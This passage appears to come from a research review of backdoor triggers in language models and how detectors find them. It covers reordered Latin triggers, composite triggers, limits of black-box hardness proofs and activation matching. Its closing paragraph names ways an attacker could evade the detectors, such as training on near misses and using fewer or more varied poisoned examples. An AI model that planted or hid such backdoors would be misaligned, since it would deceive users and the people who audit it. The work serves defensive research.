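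Other changes to a trigger also leave many backdoors working. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* reports that words other than the original trigger could set off several kinds of backdoor, and that the trigger's position in the prompt made little difference. Kulumba and colleagues tried all six orders of Gaperon's three Latin words. Five worked at least 96 per cent of the time, and the sixth, a complete reversal, worked 70 per cent. Scrambling the tokens across word boundaries reduced the rate to 12 per cent.

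The Latin trigger therefore behaves roughly like an unordered set of words, as a conjunction would. Kulumba and colleagues say that all three words must be present, but they didn't test prompts with one left out. The composite attack that *Lethe* (2025) describes is a good candidate for such a test. It spreads trigger words across different parts of a prompt and is meant to fire only when every word is present.

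### Why the hardness results don't rule these methods out

The proof that a black-box search for a k-way AND takes about 2ᵏ queries assumes that the model answers like a clean model until the complete trigger appears. This assumption fails if part of the trigger activates the backdoor, or if the model outputs its poisoned training data, because then its answer to an empty message can reveal the trigger. Activation matching avoids the bound by using internal states, which a black-box auditor can't see. The theorems about auditors who have the weights don't rule this out, because they cover specially constructed or worst-case networks, not language models trained on poisoned examples.

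The detectors offer no guarantee, since an attacker can try to remove the traces they use. Training on near misses can make a trigger more exact, and using fewer or more varied poisoned examples may reduce memorisation. Activation matching still produced useful rankings on Haselhorst and colleagues' in-house models, which were trained with both near misses and varied triggers. However, the triggers in those models were about subjects and attitudes that an ordinary collection of prompts is likely to touch on, and the one explicit conjunction had only two conditions.
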